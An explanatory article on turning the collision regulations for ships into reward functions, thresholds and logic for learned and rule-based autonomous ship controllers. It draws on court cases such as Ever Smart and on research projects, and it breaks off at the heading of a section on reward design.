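# Teaching learned ship controllers to follow collision regulations that demand judgment

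## The collision regulations and how a ship controller is trained

The Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, is the treaty that sets the traffic rules for ships. Governments concluded it in London on 20 October 1972, and it has been in force since 15 July 1977, according to the legal database i-law. It replaced rules from 1960. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, oversees the treaty. IMO's summary page, *COLREG*, lists 41 rules and four annexes, with the latest amendments in force since 2016. Rules 4 to 19 cover steering and sailing, and they matter most when one ship meets another. Much of the rest concerns lights, shapes and sound signals.

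Engineers have been building vessels that steer themselves for about two decades. Some now train the steering software by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. A ship with such a controller has to follow the same treaty rules as a ship with an officer on the bridge. Those rules mostly describe good conduct in words, requiring ships to act "early", pass at a "safe distance" and observe "good seamanship". Researchers have to turn those words into something a computer can calculate, and however they do it, they settle a question that the rules leave to the mariner.

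### What the rules require

The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* contains the full text of the COLREGs. Rule 1 applies them to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. Local authorities may make special rules for harbours, rivers and similar waters, but these must stay as close to the COLREGs as possible. The definition of a vessel covers every kind of watercraft and does not mention a crew, so uncrewed ships are not exempt. The IMO took the same position in May 2026, when it adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), its term for ships that can operate with varying degrees of independence from people. The code is voluntary for now and applies to cargo ships from 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), these ships must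 also comply with the organisation's mandatory instruments, and the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore.

Rule 2 makes the COLREGs unusual as a specification. Under its first half, an owner, master or crew has no excuse for neglecting a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" calls for. Its second half requires them to consider special circumstances, which may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Following every other rule to the letter can therefore fall short of what the treaty requires, and in an emergency it can be the wrong thing to do.

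Rules 5 to 8 apply in any visibility. Rule 5 requires a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and every other suitable means. Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the ship can take effective action and stop within an appropriate distance. It lists factors to weigh, including visibility, traffic, the ship's stopping distance and sea state, but gives no figure in knots. Rule 7 requires every vessel to work out whether a risk of collision exists, and to assume that it does if there is any doubt.

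Rule 8 governs the avoiding action. The action must be positive, seamanlike and taken in ample time, and it must leave the ships passing at a safe distance. A change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship's crew to notice by eye or on radar, and a string of small changes should be avoided. Most control engineering usually favours a series of small, smooth corrections, but at sea the other crew has to be able to recognise the manoeuvre.

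The next group, Rules 11 to 18, applies only when the ships are in sight of one another. Three types of encounter matter here. (Port is the left side of a ship as one faces forward, and starboard the right.)

Under Rule 14, a head-on encounter is one in which two power-driven ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Neither has priority, and both turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side.

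Under Rule 15, when two power-driven ships are crossing, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear and should avoid passing ahead of the other if circumstances allow. This ship is called the give-way vessel. The other is the stand-on vessel, which must at first hold its course and speed. Rule 17 sets out this duty and its limits.

Overtaking, under Rule 13, is the only encounter that the treaty defines with a number. A ship is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the beam, the line that points straight out from the other ship's side. From there at night, only the other ship's stern light would be visible. The overtaking ship must keep clear, whatever kind of vessel it is and on whichever side it passes. This duty lasts until it is past and clear, even if the angle between the two ships later looks like a crossing. A controller that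 reclassified each encounter every few seconds from the geometry alone could drop the duty halfway through the manoeuvre.

Rule 16 requires every give-way vessel, as far as possible, to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". Rule 18 adds an order of priority by type of vessel. A power-driven ship keeps out of the way of one that is not under command, one whose work restricts its movement, one that is fishing and one under sail. The overtaking rule overrides this order, so a yacht overtaking a tanker must keep clear of it.

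Rule 19 covers ships that are not in sight of one another in or near restricted visibility, such as fog. It gives each ship a duty to act instead of dividing them into give-way and stand-on vessels. A ship that detects another by radar alone must determine whether a close-quarters situation is developing and, if so, act in ample time. It should avoid turning to port for a vessel forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel, or turning towards a vessel abeam or behind. A ship that hears a fog signal apparently ahead must normally slow to the minimum speed at which it can still steer.

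Which of the two regimes applies depends on whether people could see one ship from the other, and a controller may lack that information. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the sensors that such vessels carry. Haze, rain and poor light degrade camera images. Bad weather has little effect on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), by which ships broadcast their position, course and speed, and long-wavelength radar also works well in it. A controller that uses only radar and AIS can therefore track a ship well in fog without any indication that Rule 19 has replaced Rules 13 to 16.

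### Measuring an encounter

The traditional test for risk of collision, which Rule 7 repeats, is the compass bearing. If another ship draws nearer while its direction hardly changes, the two are on course to collide. Software usually uses two quantities instead, both calculated by assuming that the ships hold course and speed. DCPA is the distance between them at the closest point of approach, and TCPA is the time until they reach it.

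Call the controlled ship the own ship and the ship it meets the target ship. Let r be the target's position relative to the own ship, and w the target's velocity minus the own ship's velocity. Then

TCPA = −(r · w) / |w|²

DCPA = |r + TCPA × w|

The dot denotes the scalar product of two vectors, which is the product of their east components plus the product of their north components. A negative TCPA means the closest point is already past and the ships are drawing apart. If w is zero, the distance never changes and the first formula is undefined, so programs treat that case separately. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two quantities, but its printed formula for the time omits the minus sign.

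For example, suppose an own ship is heading north at 8 metres per second, about 15.5 knots, and a target 3,000 m to the east and 3,500 m to the north is heading west at the same speed. With the east component first, the relative position r is (3000, 3500) and the relative velocity w is (−8, −8). Their scalar product is −24,000 − 28,000 = −52,000, and |w|² is 128, so TCPA is 52,000 / 128, or about 406 seconds. In that time the target moves 3,250 m west and 3,250 m south relative to the own ship, to (−250, 250). DCPA is the length of that vector, about 354 m.

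This is a crossing rather than a head-on meeting or an overtaking, because the courses are at right angles and neither ship is coming up from behind the other. The target lies about 41 degrees off the own ship's starboard bow, so the own ship must give way. If neither ship acts, the target will pass ahead. The bearing test is less clear-cut. After 200 seconds, the distance has fallen from about 4,600 m to 2,400 m, but the bearing has changed by only about four degrees. The officer of the watch must judge whether that change is "appreciable".

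If the own ship turned at once by 30 degrees to starboard and kept its speed, DCPA would rise to about 1,530 m and it would pass behind the target. If it instead turned 60 degrees to port, DCPA would rise further, to about 1,990 m, but it would cross ahead of the target, which Rule 15 requires it to avoid where it can. A score based on DCPA alone would rank the port turn above the starboard turn.

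Both quantities are limited because they assume that no ship manoeuvres. A target about to slow down or turn therefore has the same DCPA as one that will hold its course and speed. The instant turns in the example are also unrealistic. Ships have great inertia and respond slowly, as Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) stress in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, so a controller has to plan well ahead and cannot rely on quick corrections.

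### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning starts without any instructions for steering. It needs a policy, a function that takes a description of the situation and returns an action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. These numbers start out more or less random, so the controller initially steers more or less at random.

At each step of training, the policy receives an observation, a list of numbers that describes the scene, and returns an action, such as a change of heading. A program called the simulator then calculates how the ships move during that step. The reward function scores the step, perhaps with a small gain for progress towards the destination and a large loss for a collision. These steps repeat until the own ship arrives, hits something or runs out of time. Each such run is called an episode, and the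 next one begins with different traffic.

The learner does not maximise the score of a single step. It maximises the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones weighted less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γᴺRₙ

Here R₀ is the reward for the present step, N is the number of further steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The discount factor and the length of a step both influence how early the trained ship turns. For example, if γ is 0.99 and a collision lies 406 seconds ahead, the TCPA of the crossing above, then with one-second steps the penalty for that collision counts for less than 2% of its full size when an early turn would be due. With ten-second steps it counts for about two thirds.

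An algorithm must then adjust the network to increase the return. *A review on COLREGs-compliant navigation of autonomous surface vehicles* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) sorts the usual algorithms into three classes. Value-based methods estimate how good each situation or action is and derive the policy from those estimates. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly, and actor–critic methods combine the two. Researchers have adapted all three to ships.

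Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Hu and colleagues place among the policy-based methods, recurs throughout the ship literature. In outline, the current policy runs a batch of episodes, choosing its actions partly at random so that it tries different things. For each action the algorithm estimates an advantage A: how much better or worse the return was than a prediction made from the same situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. The word "proximal" refers to a brake on this adjustment. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

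min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. If the policy used to turn to starboard in some situation with probability 0.10, and the turn went well, the formula gives no further credit once that probability has passed 0.12. Then the algorithm gathers new episodes and repeats. The small steps keep one lucky or unlucky batch from wrecking a policy that was working.

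A ship policy typically observes its own ship's speed and heading, its position relative to the planned route, and the position, course and speed of nearby ships, often with DCPA and TCPA already calculated. At sea, these numbers would come from radar, cameras and AIS. AIS also gives a ship's type and size, which bear on Rule 18, but the IMO requires AIS only on passenger ships and on other ships above certain tonnages. Hu and colleagues list changes of speed and heading or acceleration commands as the policy's actions. When the policy sets a heading, a conventional lower-level controller operates the rudder.

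The simulator usually models the ship's forward, sideways and turning motion but leaves out roll, pitch and heave. Variety in the training traffic matters because the policy will meet encounters that it never practised. Most of the learned controllers in the review by Hu and colleagues were tested only in simulation, and only two of the studies put a trained policy on a real craft.

This training loop does not include the COLREGs. The policy learns whatever behavior raises the return, so if the reward function has no term for crossing ahead, the 60-degree turn to port is a good solution. Eriksen and colleagues describe a general difficulty for automatic ships, which is that the rules are written for human operators and contain few quantities, so someone has to supply them. A mariner interprets "early and substantial action" using training and years of watching other ships, but a reward function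 has to return a number at every step, for any traffic the simulator produces, including encounters its designer never imagined.

### Planners that do not learn

Reinforcement learning is a latecomer here. Engineers had working collision avoidance for ships long before it, and still improve it.

A recent example is the planner by Patil and colleagues, which uses velocity obstacles. For each target whose DCPA and TCPA fall below set thresholds, the planner calculates which of the own ship's velocities would lead to a collision if the target kept its course and speed. It excludes these velocities with a straight line and uses the rules to decide on which side of the forbidden region to place the line, so that the ship turns to starboard when the rules require it. From the remaining velocities, the planner chooses the one closest to the velocity the ship would otherwise have taken. If none remains,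 it stops the ship. The planner enlarges the forbidden region to allow for errors in the target's measured position and speed, and it covers shallow water with circles that it treats as obstacles. In simulated encounters with several ships, it produced safe manoeuvres that followed the rules. An engineer can also look up which line ruled out a given velocity.

In model predictive control, the controller predicts the ship's motion over some period, searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty, carries out only the first part of it, and then plans again. Eriksen and colleagues use it in the middle layer of a three-layer system. The top layer plans an energy-saving route. The middle layer labels each target as safe, overtaking, head-on, give-way, stand-on or emergency, based on the geometry and on thresholds for DCPA and TCPA, and the label affects the penalties. In a head-on encounter,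 the controller penalises positions on the target's starboard side more than those on its port side. When the own ship must give way, it penalises positions ahead of the target more than those behind it. A further term favours one clear alteration over several small ones, to follow Rule 8. A label can change only by first returning to "safe", so an overtaking ship cannot be relabelled partway through the manoeuvre. The bottom layer handles emergencies and targets that ignore the rules.

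This system avoided collision in all three scenarios that its designers simulated, some of which had several rules active at once and target ships that broke the rules. Three scenarios are a small sample, but Hu and colleagues report successful trials on the water of two planners of this general kind, one based on velocity obstacles and the other on model predictive control. It is hard to argue that a controller needs to learn anything to handle two ships that meet in open water and behave as expected.

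The case for learned controllers rests on dense traffic and complicated encounters. Patil and colleagues point out that the computing time for model predictive control can rise steeply as traffic gets denser and the prediction period gets longer, whereas a trained network does its heavy calculation in advance. People have to write a rule-based planner's rules by hand, mostly for simple encounters, and Hu and colleagues judge such planners hard to extend to complicated encounters.

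Hu and colleagues make their most ambitious argument about good seamanship, which they call the highest requirement in the COLREGs and find hard to build into traditional planners. A planner can comply with the rules and still handle a ship badly, by keeping needlessly far from other vessels or failing to notice that a target is behaving oddly. They hope that learning, together with the huge stock of recorded AIS tracks, can capture some of what experienced mariners do. When they wrote, this was more a hope than a finding, because few of the learned controllers had been tested outside a simulator. Patil and colleagues, who chose not to use learning, point out that it needs a great deal of training data and that it is hard to tell from a trained network why it turned the ship.

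Learned controllers also still require some work by hand. *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026), a paper on policies that several vessels share, says that versions of PPO with a memory of earlier observations have shown promising results in dense traffic. It adds, however, that many controllers learn the COLREGs from reward terms and penalties that researchers wrote by hand, which may make them less adaptable when the traffic changes. Eriksen and colleagues had to choose thresholds for DCPA and TCPA before their planner could apply any rule, and a researcher who writes such a reward has to choose much the same numbers.

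## Deciding what the vague rules require

Missing numbers are the most visible gap in the COLREGs and in some ways the easiest to fill. Even if the IMO published a table of distances and times, a programmer would still have to decide how to combine several factors into one safe speed, what a competent mariner would have done, and when danger justifies breaking the rules.

### Four kinds of open wording

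"Early", "substantial", "ample time" and "safe distance" each stand for a quantity. The action Rule 16 requires must begin some number of minutes before the ships meet, and the safe distance in Rule 8 is some number of metres, although the right number depends on the ships and the water. A programmer can write each term as a threshold and then debate its value.

Safe speed poses a different problem, because even with perfect measurements of every factor listed in Rule 6, a program would need a formula to weigh them and produce a speed in knots. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, Porathe considers the assumption that a ship should be able to stop within the range of visibility, but points out that in many parts of the world ships regularly sail when the crew cannot see their own bow from the bridge.

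In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) translate the duties of two power-driven ships into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. They reduce safe speed to a single maximum, which their simulated ship cannot exceed, so they leave the rule out of the set they enforce. This simplification matters little in the open-sea encounters they study, but a fixed maximum would also allow full speed in fog.

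Rule 2(a) refers to "the ordinary practice of seamen" and Rule 8(a) to "good seamanship". Both phrases stand for a body of professional knowledge, not an unspecified quantity. Mariners hold this knowledge, but nobody has written it down in full, and it changes as ships and training change.

Rule 2(b) permits a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. In a program, this becomes an exception to every other rule, and the programmer has to define the danger, decide when it is immediate and choose what the ship should do instead. Krasowski and Althoff give their emergency manoeuvre priority over everything else. But they found no explanation in the COLREGs of what minimising collision risk means, so they designed the manoeuvre on their own judgement and could not formally specify that duty or verify that their controller fulfils it.

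### Rules, standards and the case for vagueness

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, using "rule" in a narrower sense than the treaty does. A rule in this sense sets in advance what people must do, as a harbour speed limit of eight knots does. A standard names a quality, such as safe speed, and leaves a court to decide afterwards what it required in the circumstances. Rules are easy to follow and enforce, but they forbid some harmless conduct and allow some dangerous conduct because their drafters could not foresee every case. A standard can fit each case better, but people can't be sure what it requires until a court has ruled.

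The COLREGs mostly use rules to decide which ship keeps clear, and standards to decide how and when it does so. In *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, the UK Supreme Court's first judgment on a collision at sea, Briggs and Hamblen (2021) observe that the overtaking and head-on rules have precise triggers and that the rules on lights match them. The visible lights change at the overtaking boundary, so at night the crew of another vessel can see which side of the boundary they are on without measuring anything.

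They could not see a DCPA of one nautical mile in the same way. The treaty covers dinghies with outboard motors as well as tankers, and Briggs and Hamblen insist that nobody should interpret it as if every vessel had radar or AIS. Almost every vessel has a compass. A rule based on a number that only a computer could check would be a poor one for many of the people who must obey it.

Porathe argues against replacing the treaty's soft terms with miles, degrees and minutes, and would make the algorithms precise instead. With numbers, he says, the treaty would become very long and still not cover every situation. Ships' performance and seamen's training also change with time, so only general wording stays valid. His example is the crowded water off Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark, where a ship that gives way to one vessel may come into conflict with the next.

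This is a good argument for leaving the treaty alone, but the designer then has to turn the standard into a rule before the ship sails, without the facts a court would have. Two manufacturers can write different rules and each defend its own.

### How the courts supply the content

On the night of 11 February 2015, the container ship Ever Smart was leaving Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates when it struck the laden tanker Alexandra 1 just outside the port's dredged channel. Visibility was good, and the ships had been in sight of each other for about 23 minutes. Alexandra 1 was moving at one to two knots while waiting for the pilot Ever Smart was about to drop off, and it had Ever Smart on its starboard side. Ever Smart was on the wrong side of the channel, and its crew were not keeping a proper watch on the tanker.

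Rule 15 required the tanker Alexandra 1 to keep clear of Ever Smart if the encounter was a crossing. In 2017 the High Court held that it was not, and put 80% of the liability on Ever Smart. The Court of Appeal agreed, but in 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with both courts. Experienced maritime judges had therefore differed on whether the tanker had any duty to give way.

One dispute was whether a ship must be on a steady course before the crossing rules apply to it. The tanker's course over the ground had wandered between 81 and 127 degrees, and the High Court judge had described it as waiting rather than being on a course. Briggs and Hamblen held that a steady course is not required. Rule 15 does not mention a course, and a crew can measure another ship's bearing but may find it hard to tell whether its course is steady. Requiring a steady course would also leave some ships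 at risk of collision with no rule on which should give way. The bearing between these two ships had not appreciably changed for 23 minutes, which is enough under Rule 7 to establish a risk of collision. The court treated this as conclusive, so other evidence could not rebut it.

This is a problem for software that assumes constant course and speed. At two knots, a ship travels about 930 m in 15 minutes. If a program projected the tanker's track first along 81 degrees and then along 127 degrees, the two predicted positions would be about 720 m apart. The tanker's DCPA could repeatedly cross a threshold while its bearing stayed nearly the same. Briggs and Hamblen say that repeated compass bearings, rather than the closest point of approach, remain the basic method for identifying risk.

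The other dispute was over Rule 9, which requires a ship proceeding along a narrow channel to keep to the starboard side of the channel. The tanker's owners argued that this rule displaced the crossing rules because their ship was preparing to enter. The court held that Rule 9 displaces the crossing rules only once the approaching ship is on its final approach and is adjusting its course to arrive on the correct side of the channel. The crossing rules still apply to a ship that is waiting outside or passing the entrance. The other ship's crew can see a final approach but not an intention to enter, and the judges held throughout that the rules depend on what is reasonably apparent to those navigating each vessel. A programmer can apply that principle directly by making duties depend on observable movement.

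The tanker's owners also relied on good seamanship, without success. Briggs and Hamblen call compliance with the rules a first principle of good seamanship, so seamanship mostly adds precautions to the rules and seldom excuses a breach. They also read Rule 2(b) narrowly. It allows a limited departure from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, and they quote a textbook that requires "clear proof" that obeying the rules would have caused the danger.

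Even the duty that looks most exact is flexible. A stand-on vessel must "keep her course and speed", but older cases allow it to slow down for a pilot or follow a bend in a river if the other ship can reasonably tell what it is doing. Krasowski and Althoff restrict a stand-on ship to zero acceleration and zero turning. The difference may rarely matter on the open sea, but near a port, a controller trained on their version would hold its course even when the law allows it to change course.

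None of this produced a number. In the first trial, the judge had asked his nautical assessors, experienced mariners who advise the court, whether good seamanship required the tanker to stay a minimum distance from the first pair of buoys and, if so, what distance. They replied that the tanker could reasonably approach close to its own side of the entrance if it kept a good lookout.

The Supreme Court sent the case back for a new division of liability, and the High Court then considered what "early and substantial" meant for this tanker. Teare (2022), the original trial judge, accepted that a range of times could fairly count as early. He asked by what time the crew should have recognised the steady bearing, and when they should then have acted. Ever Smart's lawyers put the latest moment at 15 minutes before the collision, while the tanker's lawyers said a turn four or five minutes before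 it would have been enough. For "substantial", Teare repeated a judge's phrase from 1949, that a ship must act "handsomely", so as to leave the other ship in no possible doubt.

The court found that Alexandra 1 had failed to give way and reduced Ever Smart's share of the blame from 80% to 70%, as EGA Legal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd* reports. Ever Smart still bore most of it because a proper lookout on its bridge could have avoided the consequences of Alexandra 1's mistake. A court can divide fault, whereas a formalisation normally returns only true or false for each rule.

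Courts also judge a decision by what the mariner could know when making it. In a later collision between the Apollo and the Sydney, one argument was that the Sydney might have avoided the impact by turning to port at the last minute. Clyde & Co's *High Court paves way for 100% apportionment of collision liability* (2023) reports Teare's answer that the rules did not allow that turn at the time, and that the circumstances as they appeared to the master justified his turn to starboard. A score based only on whether the ships collided would rank the turn to port higher if it had avoided the impact.

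The Supreme Court's judgment will probably shape how the COLREGs are read for a long time, and Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, expects it to become the leading authority. But such guidance is slow and expensive to obtain. The Honourable Company of Master Mariners' *Good Seamanship and Navigation Practice* (2021), a summary for mariners, reports that the four judgments up to then total 67,291 words. Teare himself found the test for when a channel displaces the crossing rules "novel", and had to choose between two explanations of it.

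### What to assume when in doubt

Some of the treaty's rules cover uncertainty. Rule 7(a) requires a ship to assume a risk of collision when in doubt. Rule 13(c) requires a ship that is unsure whether it is overtaking to assume that it is, and therefore to keep clear. Under Rule 14(c), a ship that cannot tell whether it is meeting another head-on or crossing its path must assume the encounter is head-on and turn to starboard.

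All three assumptions favour taking action when in doubt, presumably because losing a few minutes to an unnecessary manoeuvre is better than risking the loss of a ship. Rule 14(c) also helps when two ships classify an encounter differently. If one treats it as head-on and the other as a crossing in which it must give way, both will normally turn to starboard and pass port side to port side.

These provisions help only a navigator who notices the doubt. Salter, in *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules*, describes two ships on almost parallel courses that slowly converge. The crew of the ship ahead think the other is overtaking them and must keep clear, while the crew behind think the two are crossing and the ship ahead must keep clear, so each waits for the other. Salter compares this to the 1970 collision between the Pacific Glory and the Allegro, in which neither ship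 acted until about a minute before impact. Rule 13(c) would have settled the matter if the crew behind had been unsure, but a crew confident of the wrong answer would not have applied it.

The overtaking sector begins 112.5 degrees from the other ship's bow. A program that compares one measured angle with that limit will label 112.4 degrees a crossing and 112.6 degrees an overtaking, and treat neither as doubtful. Rule 13(c) requires a ship in doubt about whether it is overtaking to assume that it is, so the program's designer has to decide what counts as doubt. If the measured angle can be wrong by 3 degrees, for instance, the program should treat its own ship as overtaking from 109.5 degrees onwards. The head-on sector needs a similar margin.

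Krasowski and Althoff assume that their controller observes the other ship without error, and they prove that at most one encounter label can apply to a pair of ships at a time. This makes the logic clean but removes the doubt that would trigger Rules 13(c) and 14(c). Anyone using their formulas with real sensors would have to account for that doubt in the angles beforehand.

### Where the numbers come from

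Designers can start by consulting mariners, through textbooks or in person. According to Porathe, the Nautical Institute, a professional body, advises navigators to aim for a closest approach of two nautical miles in the open sea and one mile in restricted waters. Salter sent scenarios to master mariners and used their answers to decide what a controller should do.

Recorded traffic is another source. Porathe suggests using AIS data from a particular area to find the ship domain, the zone around a ship that navigators tend to keep others out of, and then treating action taken outside that zone as early. The domain tends to be larger in open sea than in narrow waters, and it need not be a circle. In the crossing from the previous section, where the DCPA is 354 m, the target crosses the own ship's bow at a distance of 500 m shortly before it reaches its closest point. The target would stay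 outside a circular domain with a radius of 300 m but would enter an elliptical one reaching 600 m ahead and 300 m to each side.

AIS statistics describe what ships do, which may differ from what the law requires. An officer on a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told Porathe that the ferry always kept out of everyone's way because it was so fast and manoeuvrable. Ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør have a similar habit. A program trained on these ferries' tracks would learn that a ferry gives way even when it is the stand-on vessel. The data would also include any dangerous habits that had not yet caused a collision.

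Fuzzy membership functions deal with a different problem, the sudden jump at a threshold. Instead of calling a distance safe or unsafe, the designer gives it a degree of danger between 0 and 1. A simple version, for a DCPA of d metres, is

danger(d) = 1 if d ≤ 500; (1500 − d) / 1000 if 500 < d < 1500; 0 if d ≥ 1500

A DCPA of 900 m then has a danger of 0.6, and one of 910 m a danger of 0.59. Some designers combine such values for DCPA and TCPA into a single collision risk index. Grading danger this way makes the controller's response smoother, but designers must choose two distances instead of the one a plain threshold needs, and they must still decide how much danger justifies a turn.

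Some choices set a threshold without appearing to. In *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, Verma, Varghese and colleagues divide the horizon into 32 sectors of 11.25 degrees each and call an encounter head-on if each ship lies in the other's front sector. The sector width therefore also determines how nearly opposite the ships' headings must be.

The table compares figures from these sources with those of Krasowski and Althoff. A cable is a tenth of a nautical mile, or about 185 m.

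| What the figure defines | Value | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing distance, open sea | 2 nautical miles (3,704 m) | Nautical Institute, in Porathe | Professional advice |
| Passing distance, restricted waters | 1 nautical mile (1,852 m) | Nautical Institute, in Porathe | Professional advice |
| Passing distance, outside one port | 1.4, 2.8 or 3.8 cables (about 260, 520 or 700 m) | Ever Smart's lawyers, in Teare | Models of what the tanker could have done |
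| When to start a normal manoeuvre, ship of about 200 m | At least 12 minutes before closest approach | Salter | A master mariner's estimate |
| Zone for normal or planned manoeuvres | 10 ship lengths: 4.3 minutes for a 200 m ship at 15 knots | Textbook, in Salter | Professional advice |
| Time to react | 60 seconds | Krasowski and Althoff | Chosen parameter |
| Clear turn | 20 degrees | Krasowski and Althoff | Chosen parameter |
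| Head-on encounter | 5 degrees | Krasowski and Althoff | Chosen parameter |
| Head-on encounter | One sector of 11.25 degrees, seen from each ship | Verma and colleagues | Division of the horizon |

The rows measure different things, so they differ less than they appear to. For example, the 60 seconds is the time an operator would need to decide whether an encounter will persist, not how long before the closest approach a ship should turn. The passing distances are easier to compare. The largest is about 14 times the smallest, and much of that gap reflects the difference between open sea and the entrance to a port.

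### One crossing under several thresholds

In the earlier 354 m crossing, both ships are moving at 8 metres per second and will be closest in 406 seconds. A program might recognise a risk of collision only when the DCPA is smaller than its safe distance.

For the same ships and the same rule, the own ship's duty depends on the safe distance chosen. With a safe distance of 260 m, the smallest figure from the court case, the program finds no risk, so Rule 15 never applies. The own ship has no duty and holds its course while the target crosses its bow. With a safe distance of one nautical mile, the own ship is the give-way vessel and must take early and substantial action.

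The problem is worse if the two ships use different figures. A target with the one-mile setting would classify itself as the stand-on vessel and hold its course, waiting for a manoeuvre that the own ship's program does not require.

The lower figure is hard to defend under Rule 7 as well. A court might well say that the four-degree change in the target's bearing is not appreciable, or at least that it leaves some doubt, and either way the mariner must assume a risk of collision. The 260 m comes from a model of how far apart two ships would pass after one of them had acted, so it is not a suitable test of whether either ship needs to act.

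The threshold also determines whether a manoeuvre is large enough. If the ships could turn instantly, a starboard turn of 20 degrees, which Krasowski and Althoff accept as clear, would raise the DCPA to about 1,150 m. Raising it to one mile would take a turn of about 39 degrees, and raising it to the two miles that the Nautical Institute recommends for the open sea would take about 98 degrees, which means turning away from the destination. To keep two miles away, a ship should have acted well before this point.

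How much earlier depends on the meaning of "early". The own ship is already more than five minutes late by Salter's estimate of 12 minutes, but a 200 m ship at this speed could wait another two and a half minutes by the textbook's ten ship lengths. The same 30-degree turn to starboard would produce a DCPA of about 2,450 m at 12 minutes, 1,530 m now and 1,070 m at the textbook's limit. The three vague terms in Rules 8 and 16 are therefore connected. Once a designer has fixed the safe distance and the size of a normal turn, the geometry determines the latest acceptable time, and a separately chosen value for "early" may contradict it.

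### Two attempts to codify seamanship

Salter, a mariner at Warsash Maritime Academy in Southampton, had to explain the COLREGs to programmers for the MAXCMAS project ("Machine Executable Collision Regulations for Marine Autonomous Systems"). The project's partners included Rolls-Royce and Lloyd's Register. He first sorted the rules by visibility. For ships in sight of one another, he drew a diagram with coloured sectors around the own ship, one colour each for head-on, give-way, stand-on and overtaking encounters. Tables listed the combinations of sectors in which two ships could see each other and the rule for each.

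Those tables cover the parts of the treaty that have sharp boundaries. For the rest, Salter sent a few colleagues slides of traffic situations and asked what they would do. He sent their collected answers back to the same group until they agreed on a plan for each situation. When the algorithm handled a scenario badly, he put that scenario through the same process. MAXCMAS also has adjustable DCPA and TCPA limits that depend on the type of ship, the visibility and the type of encounter. If the other ship fails to give way, the controller waits until half the limit remains and then makes a large turn or stops.

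The limits reflect how differently ships handle. Salter calculates that a 215 m bulk carrier needs at least 2 minutes and 10 seconds to travel five of its own lengths, roughly the distance within which a ship must be able to turn 90 degrees. A 35 m ferry at 22 knots needs about 16 seconds. MAXCMAS therefore starts the bulk carrier's manoeuvre earlier than the ferry's. In simulator runs, human crews still tended to turn before the program did, and Salter notes that changing the TCPA limit would correct this.

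Salter tried to draw up a table showing which rules take precedence over others, but the mariners interpreted it differently, and he doubted that one table could fit all their views. He calls the result "contentious". Six masters given one scenario, he writes, can come up with seven views of what to do. Even those who choose the same action will differ in how far they turn and how long they hold the new course. His procedure reduces these views to a single agreed answer without recording how much the masters disagreed. This omission is important because the program cannot distinguish a situation in which all the masters agree from one in which they compromise. Salter also does not give the distance limits that MAXCMAS used, so readers cannot compare them with the other figures in the table.

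Verma and colleagues address the problem that Salter's table could not solve, using law instead of opinion. Their 2025 paper arranges the COLREGs in tiers, which a controller works through from the top. Emergencies under Rule 2(b) come first, followed by ships with special status, restricted visibility, narrow channels and then the ordinary encounter rules. In later tiers, the controller resolves conflicts, checks its chosen action and logs its reasoning. They base the order on court decisions and on legal maxims such as *lex specialis*, by which a specific rule prevails over a general one. They write the rules as short logical statements so that the controller can list every rule it applied or overrode.

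Verma and colleagues work through three scenarios by hand. In one, the own ship is overtaking a slower vessel in a narrow channel while another ship approaches the channel from starboard. The own ship has to keep clear of both and has no room to turn, so the model's output is to abandon the overtaking, slow down and stay on its side of the channel. This is sensible, and the log records how the model reached it. They say that the scenarios reproduce expert decisions, but they support the results with cases and textbooks, not a comparison with a panel of mariners.

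The model leaves out most of what this section is meant to measure. It takes the risk of collision as given, so it doesn't determine whether 354 m is too close. It ranks the duty to take early and substantial action among the others but sets no time or angle for it. The top tier applies when danger is "imminent", which the model also leaves undefined. The authors say they assume perfect sensors and leave the rules for restricted visibility to later work.

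Some of the law is also doubtful. The paper cites the Ever Smart case for reversing the normal roles in a crossing, so that a ship entering a channel must give way to a ship already in it, even if the entering ship would otherwise be the stand-on vessel. The Supreme Court created no such reversal. It held that a waiting ship with stand-on status can keep its course and speed, and that the crossing rules no longer apply once a ship is on its final approach. The paper's table of tiers describes the decision correctly. In another scenario, the model gives stand-on status to a ship whose draught confines it to the channel. Rule 18 requires only that others avoid impeding such a ship, and under Rule 8(f) it must still obey the steering rules once a risk of collision exists.

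A lawyer can find these mistakes by reading a few lines of the model, and a programmer can correct them without changing the rest. The same misreading would be much harder to find in a trained network.

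## Writing the rules into the reward

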